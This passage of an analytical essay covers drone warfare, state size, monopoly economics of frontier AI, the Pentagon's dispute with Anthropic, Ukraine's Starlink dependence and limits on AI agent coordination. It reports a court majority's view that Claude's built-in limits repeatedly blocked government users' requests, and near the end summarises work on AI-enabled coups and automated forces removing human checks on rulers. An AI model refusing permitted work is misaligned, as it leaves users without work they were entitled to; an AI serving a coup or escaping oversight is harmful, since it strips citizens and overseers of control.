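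The smaller states in that war were mostly targets. According to Horowitz and Kahn, Iran had fired 689 drones and 182 missiles at the United Arab Emirates by 2 March. They expected some Gulf states to run short of air defences within a week if the attacks continued. These states are rich and had some of the best equipment available, but they still needed help from the United States.

So far, Taiwan has only plans for using drones against an invasion. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, argue that drones could help it by wearing down an invasion force, complicating Chinese logistics and making Beijing less certain of success before a war begins. Only parts of Taiwan's coast suit a landing, so it has fewer points to cover. But Cogan and Panda say the benefit of drones depends on affordable purchases, factories that can keep working under attack, new doctrine and an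 answer to Chinese countermeasures. China is also expanding its drone capacity. If an invasion force brings enough drones to suppress Taiwan's, Taiwan could lose the advantage before the landing starts.

### Whether denial is enough

A polity can keep an enemy army out and still lose much of what makes independence valuable. Since the summer of 2026, the United States has blockaded Iran while Iran has blocked Hormuz, and neither can make the other reopen the sea. An understanding reached in June collapsed in July. *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a former American negotiator who describes the blockade as strangling the Iranians. *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (Euronews, 2026) reports that by 24 November the two sides had still not reached a deal and Iran was ordering the strait shut further.

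Iran has tried to turn its ability to deny passage through the Strait of Hormuz into control of the strait. In August it proposed a framework under which commercial ships would follow designated routes through Iranian and Omani waters. Fortune's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still shut* (2026) reports that Iran also wants to exclude military ships. It has sought transit fees as well. A power that can sink any ship may be able to charge ships for not sinking them, even if it can't protect them from anyone else. The Gulf states reject the fees and any Iranian control of the strait.

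In Hirshleifer's model, a polity needs a minimum income to survive, and a blockade can push it below that minimum without defeating its army. Small polities are especially exposed because they usually depend more on trade. Taiwan, for instance, imports nearly all of its fuel. Drones that could sink a Chinese landing fleet would be much less effective at protecting merchant ships, and China could use similar drones to scare those ships away.

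An attacker that is denied ground can also bombard the defender from a distance. Cole (2026), in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*, reports the Institute for the Study of War's view that Russia is probably increasing its long-range strikes because it is losing so many soldiers on the ground. Strikes on power and heating systems far from the front haven't made Ukraine surrender, but a country with one power station and one port might not hold out as long.

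Denying territory to an attacker may still require soldiers. Drones can make it deadly to cross a field, but someone has to occupy the trenches and towns behind it, or small groups of attackers will eventually walk in. Cheaper drones don't increase the number of citizens a small state can call on to do this. Robots may eventually ease this limit, although *Ghost in the Machine* argues that wars for survival between technological equals escalate until only large numbers of people can settle them.

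The attacker needs soldiers too, and this protects large countries better than small ones. By the same essay's figures, the Soviet Union sent about 600,000 troops to crush Czechoslovakia's reform movement in 1968, or roughly one for every 24 inhabitants. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with 150,000, about one for every 270. At the Czechoslovak ratio, occupying a polity of one million people would take about 42,000 troops. Many countries could supply that many, so a polity of that size can't count on being too big to occupy if it fails to stop an invasion at the border.

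### Will states fragment?

*The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, predicted that the microchip would reduce the advantage of organising violence on a large scale. Wealth would move online, where governments would struggle to tax it, and large states would give way to many small jurisdictions. Little of this has happened. The United Nations has gained eight members since 1997, and only three of them, Timor-Leste, Montenegro and South Sudan, were newly independent. But cheap precise weapons became common only in the past few years, so the prediction about violence has had less time to come true than the one about wealth.

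The New Atlantis revives the argument and applies it to AI and drones, as a thought experiment. Large states have always relied on distance for protection, since an invader had to cross hundreds of kilometres to reach their bases and factories, but a drone hidden in a truck can avoid that obstacle. If small groups can destroy a power station from inside the country, the state can no longer guarantee safety, which is much of its claim to be obeyed. Warlords or armed companies might then take over parts of weaker states, as the Hudson's Bay Company once governed large territories in North America.

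The essay predicts that Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia will adapt by watching their populations more closely and hardening their borders. It therefore predicts stronger incumbents in some places and disorder in others, depending on how well a state can organise a response rather than on its size. A well-run small state could survive, though the essay does not quite forecast that small polities will flourish.

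The thesis depends on drones getting through air defences, and Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, doubt that they reliably do. They studied radar engineering and found that being small, slow and low protects drones from radar less than supposed. Small size shortens the detection range only modestly. Radars often ignore slow objects, but operators can change the filter. Radars mounted on masts, hills or aircraft can see drones flying low. Current drones therefore have no systematic advantage against a modern network of linked radars and missiles. Calcara and colleagues also point out that forecasts often assume that drones will improve but air defences will not.

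The study's conclusion covers only drones above 600 kilograms. The Shahed weighs about 200 kilograms, and the quadcopters in the truck attack weighed far less. The trucks also carried the quadcopters past most of Russia's air defences before launch. So the study is strong evidence against the idea that any drone beats any defence, but much weaker evidence about the cheap weapons that the fragmentation thesis relies on.

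Effective air defence does not necessarily help small polities, because it is expensive. According to Calcara and colleagues, the Soviet Union spent fifteen times as much on launchers for anti-aircraft missiles in the 1950s and 1960s as the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If a state needs a modern network to stop drones, air defence becomes another fixed cost that large states can bear more easily. Cheap interceptors would lower that cost. The Hoover Institution essay puts the price of one Ukrainian model, the Sting, at about $3,000, far less than that of the drones it destroys.

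### Large producers and armed groups

Large states can also buy cheap weapons in greater numbers. Horowitz and Kahn think precise mass could help the most powerful countries as much as Iran or Ukraine, if the powerful countries invest in it. Vernon expects the barriers to entry to rise as armies come to need real factories, AI targeting and specialised parts that resist jamming. Whoever has the scale to provide these should gain if designs start to change more slowly. While designs become obsolete in weeks, a workshop close to the front can compete with a factory, because the factory may still be making an outdated drone. Economies of scale should favour the factory once a design lasts for years.

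The advantage of quantity depends on whether the defender can reach saturation. On a front where it can, extra drones don't help the attacker. Against cities and power stations, every additional missile or drone may get through, so the larger producer keeps its advantage however much the small state spends. A small state might therefore hold its border against a much larger neighbour but be unable to protect the cities and power stations behind it.

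Cheap weapons may also threaten a small state from within. Vernon's examples of successful drone users include rebels in Myanmar and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024. The Houthis seized Yemen's capital from a recognised government years before they began attacking ships. An armed group that wants to weaken a government doesn't have to hold ground or protect a population, so it can put all its resources into punishment, while the government has to guard every target.

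A small state has fewer targets to guard, so it can cover them all more easily, but losing any one of them does more damage. It also has fewer police and soldiers to find the workshops where armed groups assemble drones. The threat may be worst for small states that are also poor or divided, because armed groups find recruits there. A rich and cohesive city-state might face little danger from its own citizens but still have to worry about groups operating from a weaker neighbour, which it may not have enough soldiers to police.

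## Natural monopoly: making frontier AI versus using force

Small states and armed groups can get drones from many competing manufacturers, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. If its development keeps getting more expensive, a single developer might supply everyone. Several powers might still be able to use force, because armed rivals don't behave like ordinary producers. The sole developer would have to operate in some state's territory, so either the developer or that state might decide who can use the developer's systems.

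### The cost test

An industry is a natural monopoly if having one producer do all the work costs less than splitting it among several. Suppose each producer has a fixed cost Φ and a marginal cost c. If n producers make Q units in total, they spend nΦ + cQ. A single producer would spend Φ + cQ, which is (n − 1)Φ less, so with these costs one producer is always cheapest.

The next table shows how much two producers save by merging if Φ is 100 and each makes 10 units.

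| Marginal cost, c | Two producers | One merged producer | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 300 | 25.0% |
| 1 | 220 | 120 | 45.5% |
| 0.1 | 202 | 102 | 49.5% |

Merging saves 100 in every row because the merged producer pays one fixed cost instead of two. As the marginal cost falls, that 100 becomes a larger share of total spending, up to a limit of one half. A higher fixed cost increases both the amount and the percentage saved. If Φ rises to 1,000 while c stays at 10, merging saves 1,000, or 45.5 percent. The lower marginal cost and higher fixed cost that AI brings therefore both strengthen the case for one producer.

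The case for a single producer weakens as the market grows. If two producers each make 1,000 units instead of 10, with a fixed cost Φ of 100 and a unit cost c of 1, merging still saves 100, but that is only 4.5 percent of their combined spending. Customers might pay that much for a choice of supplier. The test also assumes that all units are alike. If one developer's model is better at finding software flaws and another's is better at guiding drones, a merged developer would have to give up one of them or pay for both.

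An industry can meet the test for natural monopoly and still have several producers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds significant economies of scale in AI, but predicts that a few companies will dominate rather than one.

### Why armed rivals don't merge

When two electricity companies merge, they still produce about as much electricity as before, because their customers still need it. Rival polities, by contrast, want force largely to have more of it than each other. If they merged, they could scrap much of it and save even more than the cost test implies, but polities rarely merge to save money on weapons.

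One reason is that neither polity can trust the other to share the savings. Suppose two polities have the costs in the table, with c at 1, and divide an income of 400 equally. Each gets 200, spends 110 on force and keeps 90. If one disarmed and the other kept its 10 units, they would have 290 left, or 145 each. But the armed polity could then take all 290. Companies can have a court enforce a contract between them, but no court can make an armed polity pay a disarmed one.

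If an ordinary company charges too much, its customers can switch to a competitor, and if it has no competitors, a government can regulate its prices. People who dislike the ruler who protects them would have to emigrate, which the ruler can prevent by force, and nobody can regulate a ruler who is stronger than everyone else. So even if a single provider of force has lower costs than two rivals would, it might charge its subjects more and keep the difference between what it charges and what it spends, which Lane called tribute.

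A polity can also destroy its competitors. Without a fixed cost, merging would save nothing, but high decisiveness could still leave only one survivor, which might be the less efficient producer. A high fixed cost also doesn't rule out several armed powers. The United States and the Soviet Union each paid for their own nuclear weapons for four decades, although one arsenal would have been much cheaper.

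### When rivals bid up the fixed cost

The cost test takes the fixed cost as given, but a developer chooses how much to spend on its next model. The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) examines the consequences of such choices. A sunk cost is money that a producer can't get back by leaving the market. Some sunk costs depend on technology, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Others, such as spending on advertising or research, depend on competition, because a company that spends more can take customers from its rivals. Sutton calls these costs endogenous.

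If every producer has to build the same kind of factory, a bigger market has room for more producers. If producers compete through research, a bigger market makes winning more valuable, so each spends more and there may be no room for newcomers. Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries across six countries. Where companies advertised little, as in sugar and flour, larger countries could support less concentrated markets, but heavily advertised industries, such as soft drinks, stayed concentrated however large the country was.

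To illustrate the argument with the ratio formula, suppose n developers compete for total profits of S, and each one's share depends on its research spending. Each raises its spending to m(n − 1)S/n², where m is decisiveness, beyond which extra spending would bring in less than it costs. The table uses S = 1,000 and m = 1.5.

| Developers | Research spending by each | Profits won by each | Left after research |
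|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 375 | 500 | 125 |
| 3 | 333 | 333 | 0 |
| 4 | 281 | 250 | −31 |

Three developers can just cover their costs, and a fourth would push them all into losses. A single developer would not stay alone for long, since a second could enter and make a profit of 125. If total profits grow to 10,000, every amount of money in the table grows tenfold, so a fourth developer would still cause losses for all. If research instead cost each developer a fixed 100, profits of 1,000 would support ten developers and profits of 10,000 would support a hundred.

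The maximum number of developers is m/(m − 1), which is six when m is 1.2 and two when m is 2. When m is above 2, two developers can't both cover their costs, so the industry could end up with one. When m is 1 or less, there is no maximum.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, describe similar pressure in the AI industry. In their model, customers care how good an AI system is compared with its rivals, so each advance by one developer lowers the value of the others' systems, and a leader that stops investing soon loses its lead. When AI gets cheaper, customers use so much more of it that total spending rises, and developers have more revenue to compete for.

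In Zhang and Zhang's model, one developer can also end up with most of the market. Feedback from users helps a developer improve its system, which attracts more users. If developers learn from this data quickly enough relative to how fast it goes out of date, a small lead can keep growing. Their simulations show that this could happen but don't measure how strong this effect is in practice.

Governments competing over frontier AI should bid up its cost as companies do, so Sutton's argument predicts a few large rivals. These states would be harder to push out than unprofitable companies, because a state that gives up may lose a war. More states might therefore stay in the competition than profits alone would justify, provided they can afford it.

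### How concentrated the AI industry is

The market for AI services broadly fits this prediction. Du measures its concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all companies. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four companies with equal shares score 2,500.

| Measure | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 4,558 | 2,086 |
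| OpenAI's share | 65% | 34% |
| DeepSeek's share | 0% | 13% |
| Share of the four largest companies | About 95% | 81% |

The concentration index fell by more than half while the cost of training leading models rose quickly. Its 2026 value is equivalent to a market split equally among about five companies, compared with about two in 2023. Du calls the market moderately concentrated because the index is below 2,500, the threshold Du uses for high concentration. But American competition authorities lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, and by their standard the market is still highly concentrated.

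Du had to estimate market shares indirectly, without data on each company's sales. The estimates cover both cheap models and the best ones, so concentration among frontier systems could well be higher.

Developers seem to recover their training costs largely by having many users. Across 18 models, Du finds that models that cost twice as much to train tend to be priced only about 35 percent higher. This estimate is imprecise, and it drops to about 9 percent when Du accounts for differences between companies. A developer with few customers would have to charge each of them much more, so scale still matters even though the market has several suppliers.

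Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another way to avoid paying the fixed cost twice. Suppose one developer in the cost example pays the 100 and publishes its model. A second user can then run 10 units without paying the 100. Together they spend 120, the same as a merged producer, but remain independent. The developer still has to pay the 100 and give up some of the income the model could have earned. Du also finds that major open releases lead other companies to cut their prices, so even customers who never download a model benefit.

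*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that AI will come to resemble the electricity grid, with several providers and near-commodity prices. But the grid's wires are a textbook natural monopoly even where many power stations compete, and AI could have similar bottlenecks. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) examines a company that controls a leading model and also sells applications that use it. Such a company could give rival applications worse access, much as the developer of a targeting model could disadvantage other makers of weapons software. The paper's calculations assume one dominant provider, although it counts three major ones selling to businesses in April 2026. Competition among them should reduce this danger.

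### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Armed forces have fewer suppliers to choose from than other customers, because a company needs security clearance to do classified work. Anthropic got its clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the federal court ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). In July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million over two years.

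That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. If Anthropic did not agree within three days, the Pentagon would bar it as a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

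A buyer with good alternatives can reasonably bar a supplier, but compulsion makes more sense if it has none. The Pentagon barred Anthropic, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, which suggests that they thought Claude was replaceable. But they allowed six months for the change, and Severini notes that the military went on using Claude in its strikes on Iran. Within two months, White House officials were discussing Anthropic's newer Mythos model with the company, and journalists reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Competition had weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, and the new model seems to have partly restored it.

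Anthropic had leverage only before it delivered a model. The Northern District of California found that the company cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the military has installed it. Anthropic also cannot see what military users ask, so it does not get the feedback that Zhang and Zhang expect to help market leaders. The two remaining restrictions existed only in the contract.

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic had wanted the military to call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception. That would have come close to a veto over operations. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

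The California court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold a ban under a different law (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority said that Claude's built-in limits had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that it would perform when needed. The California ruling describes one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but attributes them to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version.

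The appeals court's majority held that weighing such risks is up to the President and the Secretary of War, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. That ruling may not be final, since Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. Even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, but the two courts disagree about how far a government can go in punishing a supplier.

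### Competence or control

If a supplier became irreplaceable, its government could try to seize it. Severini thinks this would fail because a modern defence company's value lies in its ability to innovate quickly, and its staff could leave for a competitor. That objection is weaker if the company is a monopoly, since its staff would have no comparable employer to join. The government would also get a working AI model, which would keep its military value until a rival surpassed it. Seizure might therefore help in a short war even if it made the company less able to compete in the long run.

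Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state cannot both get the most from private experts and fully control them. Strict control makes experts less useful, while leaving them alone lets them neglect what the state wants or sell it to rivals. Faster technological change makes private expertise more valuable, and more intense geopolitical competition makes control more urgent, so the balance depends on both. Johansen and Kruck trace American policy on autonomous weapons through four periods.

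| Period | Technological change | Geopolitical competition | Main American approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Joint research with private and academic experts |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Voluntary guidelines |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Building the state's own capacity |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Heavy use of companies under binding rules |

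The third period gives some support to Severini's doubts about nationalisation. The Pentagon expanded its own research but struggled to compete with private companies for experts. A Navy programme to build a combat drone instead produced one that refuels aircraft. Dissatisfaction with each approach led to the next, and Johansen and Kruck doubt that binding rules will be more stable.

The theory fits all four periods, but they are a weak test because they cover only one country and each combination of the theory's two drivers occurs only once. The theory also requires technological change to have slowed in the mid-to-late 2010s, when researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Johansen and Kruck base their claim of a slowdown partly on patent counts, which are a crude measure of how important inventions are.

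A state can ease the trade-off by keeping several suppliers, because it can then influence a company by threatening to switch to another. In the cost example with c at 1, two suppliers cost 220 and one costs 120, so the state pays an extra 100 to be able to switch.

### When the supplier is foreign

Most countries have no frontier AI developer of their own to regulate or seize, and they could come to depend on a foreign one, as Ukraine depends on SpaceX for Starlink. Averre (2026) writes in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* that SpaceX has close to a monopoly on the fast, mobile satellite links that modern armed forces need.

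The Starlink restrictions that hampered Ukraine's drones and air defences in October 2026 worked by disconnecting terminals that moved too fast. On 14 October Ukraine's military reported that its drones were losing their connections above 160 kilometres per hour, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour the next day and rose again a day later. A speed limit can disable fast drones while leaving stationary terminals connected, so whoever set it could choose which activities to disrupt.

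Accounts differ on who was responsible for the limits on Starlink. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says that SpaceX acted at the White House's request and without warning. Meduza, citing sources in the Western press, also points to the Trump administration. But *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) attributes the limits to Musk. Severini notes that Musk had also denied Ukraine the use of Starlink in waters off Crimea earlier in the war. In practice, Ukraine needs the agreement of both SpaceX and the American government, because either can interrupt the service.

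A government can usually block a company's sales more easily than it can force the company to sell on the government's terms. Johansen and Kruck describe how the United States banned exports of AI chips to China despite criticism from American chip producers. But the Pentagon paid the price SpaceX demanded for Starlink, and it barred Anthropic instead of compelling the company to supply Claude. A monopoly may therefore give a supplier bargaining power with its own government, and give that government leverage over other countries. However, these are only a few cases, and American courts protect companies more than courts in many other countries would.

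How the supplier delivers its product matters as much as how many competitors it has. Starlink is a continuous service, so its owner can change it at any moment. Claude, once installed at the Pentagon, was more like a weapon the Pentagon had bought. A foreign army that uses a frontier model over the internet would depend on the developer as Ukraine depends on Starlink's owner. If the army ran a copy on its own computers, a developer that cut it off could deny it only later versions. Developers have good reason to prefer providing access over the internet, since a copy on someone else's computers is easier to steal. An open-weight model gives its user the most independence, because nobody can withdraw it.

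Ukraine's allies now want their own satellite networks, according to Tucker and Lawrence. If each builds one, each will pay a fixed cost that a shared network would incur only once. On 27 October, the Ukrainian company HIMERA and its Danish partner GomSpace announced a successful test of the first satellite in a planned Ukrainian network, although Averre warns that the network may never match Starlink's scale. Ukraine needed SpaceX only to launch the satellite, and the company cannot switch it off.

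## Coordination, obedience and the upper limit on size

Even a polity that owns its drones, models and satellites has to get many people and machines to act together and follow orders. This gets harder as the numbers grow, which has limited the size of armies and states. AI might lift that limit, and it might also let rulers do without the cooperation of the people they rule.

### Why large forces are hard to control

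Orders lose accuracy as they pass from one person to the next. Suppose each officer directs ten subordinates and passes on an order correctly 95 percent of the time. In an army of a million, an order passes through six levels and arrives intact about 74 percent of the time. A hierarchy keeps this problem manageable, since an army ten times as large needs only one more level. The burden of coordination grows much faster when people have to deal with one another directly, because ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

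Commanders also have aims of their own. In the thirteenth century, Mongol horsemen could ride separately for days and then converge on one place, which gave their commanders many chances to change sides. In *The future of war is the future of society*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2025) argues that the Mongols needed social reforms to prevent such betrayals. Most of their bow and stirrup technology was about a thousand years old, so in this account earlier steppe armies had the weapons to conquer as much but lacked the organisation.

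Ordinary soldiers can refuse to fight, and Severini points to draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny in the war in Ukraine. Rulers have to spend money on pay, supervision and punishment to prevent this.

Supply once limited the size of armies too. Armies mostly fed themselves from the land they marched through, and Napoleon's had to move quickly partly to avoid starving. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that technology raised the limit, since no state could have fed an army of millions before the railway, or easily commanded one before the telegraph.

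### Competence and coordination

The clearest model of how AI could raise the limit again is about firms. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) separates competence from coordination. Competence is how well an agent, human or AI, performs a task such as writing code. Coordination is how well agents work together as their number grows. For a drone force, hitting a target more often would be competence, and combining hundreds of drones in one attack would be coordination.

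In their illustrative example, a firm with n agents produces this much per agent:

L × exp(φn/(1 + n)) × (1 + n)ʸ⁻¹.

L is competence. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off, and φ sets its size. The last term combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the cost of spreading attention across more of them, and y is coordination. When y is below 1, the cost eventually outweighs the benefits, and output per agent peaks when the number of agents is

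φ/(1 − y) − 1.

L does not appear in this formula because greater competence raises output by the same percentage at every size. The next table uses the paper's value of 1.75 for φ and sets competence to 1.

| Coordination, y | Best number of agents | Output per agent at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 5.75 |

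In the paper's example, human coders have a y of 0.75. Twelve of them produce a total of 59.5 in two firms of six, but only 57.2 in a single firm of twelve. When y is just below 1, a small improvement in coordination greatly increases the best size. Raising y from 0.97 to 0.99 triples it, although each agent produces only about 10 percent more.

Once y reaches 1, a larger firm always produces more per agent than a smaller one. Above 1, output per agent grows without bound as the firm gets larger, and a single giant AI firm takes over any market large enough to absorb its output. In a small market, the firm runs out of customers first.

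Human organisations fall short of this threshold for reasons that may not apply to AI. People have limited attention and memory, lose information when they explain things to one another, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, can hand over all their work in progress, and can pursue a single objective. Imas and colleagues leave open whether AI will cross the threshold.

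Even if AI agents coordinated well enough to have no size limit on their own, including people could keep the limit in place, because the model uses the average coordination, y, of everyone in the firm. Suppose AI agents have a y of 1.05 and people have 0.75. A workforce that is one-fifth human averages 0.99, so its best size is 174. The limit disappears only when people make up one-sixth of the workforce or less. An army that involved people in many of its decisions might therefore stay limited in size. The average is a crude measure, though, since one slow decision at the top of a hierarchy can hold up everyone below.

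### How well AI agents work together now

Current AI agents appear to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that y is between 0.48 and 0.68 for teams of AI agents, which means that doubling the number of agents raises output by 39 to 60 percent. With these values in the formula above, the best team would have only two to four members.

Other evidence also suggests that AI agents have trouble coordinating. In one set of tests that Imas and colleagues cite, teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks because they misunderstood one another, lost information in handovers or failed to check results. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs by leading models to coordination among agents. OpenAI has run thousands of agents at once on open mathematical problems, but its researchers find that agents in training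 easily settle into working alone instead of dividing up the work.

Communication is one reason for an upper limit on size. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rises with the number of agents and then falls, while the amount of text they process grows with the square of their number. Ten times as many agents therefore cost about a hundred times as much to run. Copies of a model may also repeat one another's mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, and in some cases that number cannot exceed a fixed limit, however many agents join.

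Better individual agents do not necessarily make better teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) finds that adding agents tends to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeds more than 45 percent of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordinating them still takes effort. Its statistical model explains well under half of the variation between cases, so 45 percent is only a rough guide. The AI models tested are also at least a year old.

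How well a team of agents scales depends heavily on how it divides the work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) finds that teams whose members receive their tasks in advance get faster with size much as groups of computers do, while teams that organise themselves suffer from conflicting changes, too much communication and waiting for slow members. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise finds that a fixed structure lets a team grow larger before coordination overhead dominates. These results are encouraging for an army that wants to send a thousand drones against a thousand known targets, since each drone can have its task before launch, but less so for one that has to improvise together after the enemy does something unexpected.

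The estimates of y also leave out speed, which Imas and colleagues consider a major advantage of using many agents. A commander may pay for a hundred agents to finish a plan in an hour if one agent would take until the next day.

### From firms to armies

The formula gives the size at which output per agent is highest, which suits a firm that can split in two when it gets too big. A state at war cares more about its total force. With y at 0.75, sixty agents in one organisation produce 27 percent less each than six do, but over seven times as much altogether. Poor coordination makes a large army less cost-effective, but not weaker than a small one. The limit on army size is therefore less strict than the formula suggests, and better coordination would help most where a state already has the money and chips to expand.

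For the threshold at 1 to matter in war, AI agents would have to do most of the fighting and governing, including holding ground and policing cities, and stay in contact under attack. In the model, coordination is a fixed trait of the agents, but an enemy that jams their communications could push it back below 1 during a battle. The agents' shared objective would also have to be the ruler's, because copies that agree on the wrong target can still coordinate very well.

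The extra force must also be worth having, just as the giant firm needs a market for its output. A state that can already hold its whole border gains little from a larger army unless it wants to conquer another state. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single giant firm from emerging in practice. A government could override regulations and contracts at home, but it would still be short of chips and factories.

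Even perfect coordination among machines would remove only some of the disadvantages of a large state. It could lower the expense of administering distant provinces, which is part of the distance cost g in the size-of-states model, but people who dislike a distant government's policies would still dislike them. How much a ruler has to care about their dislike depends on whether the ruler needs these people.

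### Mass armies and political bargaining

A ruler who needs much of the population to fight may have to offer something in return. Scholars including Margaret Levi have used this idea to explain why states granted citizenship and political rights to those who served in their armies. Onorato and colleagues mention that a handful of countries adopted universal suffrage around the First World War. They also mention that China's Communists abolished landlords' privileges while raising an army in the 1940s, an example of equal rights without democracy.

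Onorato and colleagues provide good evidence for the military half of this argument. They collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and compared the years in which each was at war.

| Change | Associated difference in wartime |
|---|---|
| After 1789, the French Revolution | No clear difference in army size |
| After 1859, the first major military use of railways | About 2 million more troops |
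| Each additional 1,000 kilometres of railway | About 44,000 more troops |
| After 1970, when effective cruise missiles were appearing | About 1.2 million fewer troops |

After 1859, the share of the population in the armed forces also rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 1.6 percent in the eighteenth century. These are correlations, and excluding the two world wars changes the railway estimates considerably. But governments that expected a war did not generally build more track, so plans for large armies are less likely to explain the railways.

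Truly universal conscription came mostly after the railways. Many states had conscripted soldiers earlier, but the rich could usually avoid serving. In France, they could pay for a replacement until 1872, and some groups had other ways to avoid service until 1905. When armies grew into the millions, governments needed the middle classes as well as peasants and the urban poor.

The evidence for the political half is weaker. Democracies had a larger share of their people in the military, by about 1.3 percentage points, but their armies were no larger overall. People may fight more willingly for a government they helped choose, but this doesn't establish that rulers granted rights to get soldiers. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany also raised enormous armies. A commenter on the online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* objects that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted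 knights by about 1500, centuries before democracy became common. A partial answer may be that guns made peasants useful as soldiers long before railways let states feed millions of them.

Armies also shrank after 1970 without a matching loss of rights, and many countries became democracies over the following decades. This suggests that military service was not the only source of citizens' bargaining power. Governments still needed people to work and pay taxes, and police and soldiers to enforce their orders, but AI could reduce both needs.

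### Force without soldiers

Guns gave ordinary people military value because they were cheap and easy to learn. Smith's example is a farmer who, after two weeks' practice, could shoot a mounted archer who had trained all his life. Smith expects that era to end when autonomous drones become cheaper than infantry. War would then depend more on capital and on knowing how to use AI.

Severini concludes that a government that relies on robots no longer has to keep the consent of the people who would otherwise fight for it, because robots do not desert, dodge the draft or mutiny. This shifts some power from citizens to the firms that make the robots.

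Machines could also replace the people who protect a government from its own citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways police and soldiers restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, such as orders to shoot protesters, and if the government harms them or their families too much, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automation weakens both restraints. AI surveillance might also let a government break up protests before they grow large enough to threaten it.

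*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends this to dictators, who currently depend on other people to run the state. A dictator with loyal drones, robots and automated officials could suppress an uprising without human help. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could also use AI to take power in the first place. The leaders of a coup now need many officers to join them and many more soldiers to obey, and any of these people might warn the government. With an automated army, the leaders might need only whoever can give it orders.

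Rulers have avoided depending on their own subjects before, by hiring foreign soldiers. About half of the Dutch Republic's soldiers in the seventeenth century were foreign, as were more than four-fifths of those under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. But mercenaries cost money, and rulers often had to ask representative assemblies for it. Onorato and colleagues find some evidence that states whose assemblies could approve or refuse taxes raised larger armies. An automated army would also cost money, so citizens could keep some bargaining power as taxpayers after losing it as soldiers, unless AI also did most of the work that produces the tax revenue.

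### Whom rulers would still depend on

An automated army still needs people to build, repair and update it. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* imagines a state organised around at most a few hundred technology leaders and thousands or tens of thousands of exceptional engineers. A ruler could pay and watch this group more easily than a conscript army, but its members would be harder to replace. They would also find it easier to act together, although Severini sees little coordination so far among the companies and executives who have opposed governments. Rulers who buy from abroad would also depend on foreign suppliers, as Ukraine depends on SpaceX.

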